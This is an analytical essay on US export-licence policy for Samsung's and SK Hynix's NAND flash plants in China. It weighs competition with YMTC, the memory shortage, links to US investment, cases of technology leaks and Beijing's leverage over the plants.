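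Washington also wanted to keep allied companies ahead of Chinese ones. The Diplomat (2025) writes that the Biden administration did not intend to hamper the Korean plants, but KLA, a US maker of inspection equipment, quickly stopped sales and service to advanced plants in China. VEU status addressed this problem. Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* calls the Trump administration's word "loophole" rather misleading, because the Biden administration designed the policy carefully and consulted allies.

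The Trump administration has put more emphasis on American companies. When BIS announced the end of VEU status, Jeffrey Kessler objected particularly to loopholes "that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". He didn't accuse the Korean plants of leaking technology.

The remaining aims are to bring factories to the US and secure enough memory for AI. On December 4, 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, on companies that don't manufacture in the US, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). A day earlier, the US Trade Representative had published a finding that South Korea has too much manufacturing capacity, citing memory chips as an example despite a memory shortage, and proposed considering duties of up to 25% on Korean products. The proposed duties exclude semiconductors, according to a Korea Herald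 report cited in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026).

### Would newer Korean plants hold back YMTC?

Supporters of the upgrades argue that if Samsung and SK Hynix can't modernize their plants in China, YMTC will take their customers. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, made a version of this argument in 2025. According to a post on SemiWiki, he thought that restricting the Korean-owned plants could help both Micron and Chinese suppliers, and that without further action against YMTC and CXMT, the restrictions risked increasing Chinese market share at South Korea's expense.

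YMTC's share of the Chinese market rose by more than ten percentage points after the US tightened the rules. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported that regulatory obstacles had limited the Korean upgrades and reduced both companies' market share. The restrictions probably contributed to YMTC's rise, but its higher output during the shortage seems to have mattered more.

The upgrades could matter more from now on. At Samsung's target rate for December 2027, Xi'an would process 40,000 V9 wafers a month. By the earlier density estimates, a year's output at that rate would hold 21 exabytes more than the same number of V8 wafers, or 38 exabytes more than V6 wafers. Omdia expects YMTC to process 486,000 more wafers in 2027 than in 2026. If each held as much as a V9 wafer, they would add 66 exabytes. Samsung's conversion would add about a third to three-fifths as much storage as YMTC's growth.

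But much of that storage wouldn't compete directly with YMTC's. Samsung plans to sell it to data centers around the world, while YMTC sells mostly to Chinese customers, who often prefer a domestic supplier. The added storage would affect YMTC mainly by lowering prices. If YMTC's sales volume and costs had stayed the same, 10% lower prices would have reduced its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 by about 4.7 billion yuan, or 14% of its profit that quarter. Lower prices would leave YMTC less money for new plants, but they would also reduce Samsung's and SK Hynix's income.

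Advocates of tighter controls would rather restrict YMTC itself. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* concluded after two years of controls that Chinese chip companies were thriving, and called for stricter rules and better enforcement. McGuire cites a congressional investigation that found that YMTC was among the 30 biggest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. The US could do far more to slow YMTC by blocking those sales than by letting Samsung upgrade.

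It could also do both, which would fit Miller's argument, but McGuire's preferred remedy makes that harder. McGuire wants the US to ban exports to anywhere in China of any tool that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. The testimony doesn't discuss Korean-owned plants, but without an exemption they would lose access to new American tools. McGuire argues that a country-wide rule is easier to enforce and leaves fewer chances to divert machines inside China. An exemption for Samsung and SK Hynix would bring back some of that risk, although their plants are few, large and easy to identify.

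Refusing licenses also gives the Korean companies a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Naura, whose machines they were already testing in the summer of 2026. Having demanding foreign customers would help those toolmakers improve, which McGuire would dislike. His proposal to bar plants anywhere from using American and Chinese tools together would prevent this. But a company that can't get enough American tools for a plant in China might then have to either wind the plant down or equip it without American tools.

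### Would the upgrades ease the shortage?

Global Times is right that upgrading plants in China is the quickest way to get more memory. It quotes a telecom analyst who calls China "effectively the only practical choice" for companies that need to expand fast. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's press group, though, and Beijing benefits from foreign investment and would like South Korea to cooperate less with US controls.

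The Xi'an upgrade would add a modest amount of supply. Samsung's 40,000 wafers a month there are about a tenth of its flash wafers, and the company ships about a quarter of the world's flash. Assuming its average wafer holds about as much as a V8 wafer, the upgrade would increase world supply by roughly 1% if it replaced V8 and 2% if it replaced V6. That would have covered between a quarter and half of the 2026 shortage. By the same method, filling SK Hynix's empty building would add about 5%, enough to cover the whole shortage.

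Neither upgrade would be finished in time to ease the memory shortage. Samsung won't reach its target until the end of 2027, and TrendForce expects a surplus of flash that year. Ma cites a warning from Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, that memory shortages could get worse in 2027 and 2028. But Micron profits when customers fear a shortage, and the warning is most convincing for DRAM, which the Xi'an and Dalian plants don't make. The upgrades would therefore be more useful if the surplus forecast proves wrong than as a way to end the shortage.

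McGuire also warns that if the world comes to depend on China for any type of chip manufacturing, Beijing could disrupt supplies and "potentially hold the global technology industry hostage". McGuire is mainly concerned with Chinese manufacturers, but the Chinese government also has power over Korean-owned plants on its territory.

### Does investment in China help or hurt investment in America?

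SK Hynix argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for flash plants in New York. An industry official quoted by Nam described the company's position as a dilemma that was difficult "to resolve as a single company". The US wants to have chip factories at home and keep chipmaking technology from China. James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can’t succeed without South Korea*, an essay in Asia Times, that pursuing both goals risks putting heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation the US needs.

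Chinese analysts drew the same lesson when Solidigm withdrew. One of them, Tian Feng, told Ma that China was a "cash flow engine and cost anchor" for the Korean companies. Tian also argued that a long delay can end a project even if the government never formally refuses a license. That fits what happened in New York, although falling flash prices also contributed.

The argument's weakness is that SK Hynix earned enough elsewhere to pay for the New York plants. Kessler could reasonably ask why the US should license equipment for China to finance a project the company could afford anyway. A license would have been easier to defend if it had depended on progress in America. For example, BIS could have approved tools for Dalian in batches as Solidigm reached construction milestones. The company was refining its applications with the Commerce Department, so the two sides may have discussed something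 similar.

Critics of the upgrades worry, conversely, that spending in China reduces the companies' investment in the US or South Korea. So far the sums are too small to matter much. SK Hynix's reported investment in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025 was less than 4% of its worldwide spending on property, plants and equipment. Samsung reported about $330 million for Xi'an that year, compared with a total of $37 billion for its factory project in Texas, according to Asia News Network's *When the chips are down*. The two companies are also building a chip cluster in South Korea for 600 trillion won, more than $400 billion. The reported figures for China may leave out some equipment, and filling the empty building in Dalian would cost far more than SK Hynix spent there in 2025. Even so, American plants compete for the companies' money mainly with plants in South Korea.

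Washington also threatens tariffs to attract factories. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in January 2026 that Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers could face duties of up to 100% unless they committed to more production in the US. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, replied that this would probably raise American prices sharply because those companies dominate the market (BusinessWorld's *S. Korea's Lee plays down proposed US chip tariffs* (2026)). He is probably right during a shortage, when buyers have few alternatives. Tariffs might still persuade a company to build in America, but customers would pay more for years before the plant opened.

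The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends giving South Korea certainty about tariffs and deciding export licenses faster for priority projects. Even a quick refusal would have helped Solidigm, which spent more than three months negotiating as its tax credit deadline approached.

### Do the plants leak technology?

South Korean prosecutors have brought several cases over memory technology that employees allegedly passed to Chinese companies or tried to use in China. The table lists four of the most relevant.

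| Charges brought | What prosecutors alleged | Where the technology came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A former Samsung executive used stolen plans to try to build a copy of a Samsung chip plant near the one in Xi'an | Mainly people recruited from Korean companies | The executive denied the charges; the plant was never built because an investor didn't provide the money |
| January 2024 | A former Samsung manager passed DRAM manufacturing technology to CXMT | Korea | Seven years in prison at first instance (February 2025) |
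| May 2025 | An SK Hynix employee posted to China copied image-sensor and chip-bonding secrets for a job at Huawei's chip unit | The company's Chinese subsidiary | Awaiting trial when announced |
| December 2025 | Ten people, including former Samsung executives and researchers, gave CXMT a newer DRAM process | Korea | Awaiting trial when announced |

The two CXMT cases were probably the most damaging, and keeping old equipment in Xi'an wouldn't have prevented either, because Samsung doesn't make DRAM in China. In the December 2025 case, prosecutors said a researcher had copied details of several hundred manufacturing steps by hand before leaving Samsung. Chinese companies can recruit such engineers in South Korea whether or not Samsung has a plant in China.

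The Huawei case shows that a posting in China can also give an employee the opportunity to take technology. But the employee allegedly took image-sensor technology and a bonding method for HBM, which have little to do with the flash lines in Dalian. None of the four cases involves YMTC.

This evidence undercounts know-how that leaves with Chinese employees, because Korean prosecutors mostly learn about Korean employees and documents taken from Korean companies. A Chinese technician who spends five years running etchers in Xi'an and then joins YMTC may break no law, and the case would probably not reach a court in Seoul. Something similar happened in the car industry. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a New York Times report that most of Tesla's early employees in China now work for Chinese competitors. CSIS warns against drawing firm conclusions about export controls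 from such anecdotes, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

The most important technical question is how much YMTC could learn from V9. YMTC already makes a chip with a similar number of layers, and it was ahead of Samsung in wafer bonding. It seems to be weaker at etching very deep holes, which V9's decks of about 143 layers require. Anyone can cut open a V9 chip and measure the holes, but this doesn't reveal the gas mixtures, temperatures and timing used to make them. Engineers who move from Xi'an to YMTC could bring some of that knowledge, and YMTC has many Western machines on which to try it.

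Some of the knowledge would be hard to transfer. Etching settings depend on the model of machine, the films in the stack and the steps before and after etching, and YMTC's process differs from Samsung's. By the end of 2027, Samsung will have been mass-producing V9 for more than three and a half years. A leak about V9 could save YMTC some time, but probably less than one about Samsung's next generation, V10, which Samsung is keeping in South Korea for now.

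The machines also stay in China. If Beijing seized a plant, or Samsung sold it, a Chinese company could end up with American etchers that it couldn't legally import. These tools need regular spare parts and expert service, and KLA's withdrawal in 2022 showed how quickly an American supplier can stop providing both. McGuire points out that Dutch and Japanese companies still service machines at advanced Chinese plants, so withdrawing parts and service is a much better safeguard for American tools than for others.

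### Does Beijing gain leverage over the companies?

China could already do serious harm to both companies. Dalian is Solidigm's only source of flash, and Xi'an makes about a third of Samsung's. Beijing could delay permits, restrict exports or start an investigation. In October 2025, just after the Dutch government took control of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world ran short of simple but essential chips. The circumstances were unusual, but Beijing showed that it was willing to hold back chips made on its territory.

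An upgrade would make that kind of pressure more effective. Xi'an now makes many older chips that Samsung could replace or do without. Once the plant makes V9 for data-center drives, a stoppage would affect some of Samsung's most valuable customers, including American ones. SK Hynix would become more exposed if it increased Dalian's wafer output by half.

Refusing upgrades would reduce the exposure only slowly, as the plants lost importance, and Solidigm would remain vulnerable in the meantime. Interfering with the plants would also hurt China, by putting jobs and tax revenue at risk and making foreign companies more hesitant to invest. These harms make a sudden stoppage unlikely in normal times, but they are a weaker deterrent in a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing might accept much larger losses.

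Beijing also tries to influence the Korean companies through its media. Global Times' *Simply following US priorities risks S.Korea’s industrial interests* (2026) warned in July that South Korea could lose control of its industrial development. In November, according to James Jungbok Lee, another commentary in the newspaper urged Korean chipmakers to resist US pressure. Lee acknowledges that Beijing has an interest in separating Seoul from Washington, but thinks the criticism raises a fair question about whether US policy has given enough weight to Korean companies' commercial interests.

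Seoul has tried to avoid choosing a side. In August 2025 President Lee told American and Korean executives that the two countries' chip industries were symbiotic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Korea-U.S. Business Leaders*. Notebookcheck reports that South Korean officials considered the annual licenses workable but worried about the added bureaucracy. Executives at Samsung and SK Hynix openly say geopolitical tension is damaging their business in China, according to Kommersant.

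### Which upgrades are worth allowing?

Samsung's conversion of V6 lines is the easiest upgrade to justify. It replaces chips that are losing customers, and the new technology will be several years old by the time Xi'an makes it in volume. The US could limit the risk by counting the new machines, keeping V10 out of Xi'an and requiring Samsung to retire the old lines. Samsung would gain more bargaining power over Chinese customers, and YMTC would gain relatively little knowledge.

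The move to 240 layers in Dalian's existing building is similar. YMTC already makes a 232-layer chip, so limiting Solidigm to 192 layers would keep few secrets from YMTC and make Solidigm's drives less competitive. If SK Hynix stayed with floating gates, the process would also be less useful to YMTC, whose flash uses charge traps.

Equipping the empty building would greatly increase flash-memory output, but it would also put more American machines in China and increase dependence on one site there. While SK Hynix was offering to invest $45 billion in New York, the US could weigh those risks against gaining a large American plant. Now no plant is on offer and a surplus is forecast for 2027, so Washington loses little by waiting. That would change if the shortage lasted longer than TrendForce expects or if Solidigm chose another American site.

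The case is weakest for research in Dalian on chips with more than 300 layers. It would train engineers in China on a generation of chips that YMTC hasn't yet brought to market, and it wouldn't supply any data center in the near term. SK Hynix reportedly wanted the research partly to prepare for production in the US, but it already makes 321-layer flash in South Korea and could do much of the work there.
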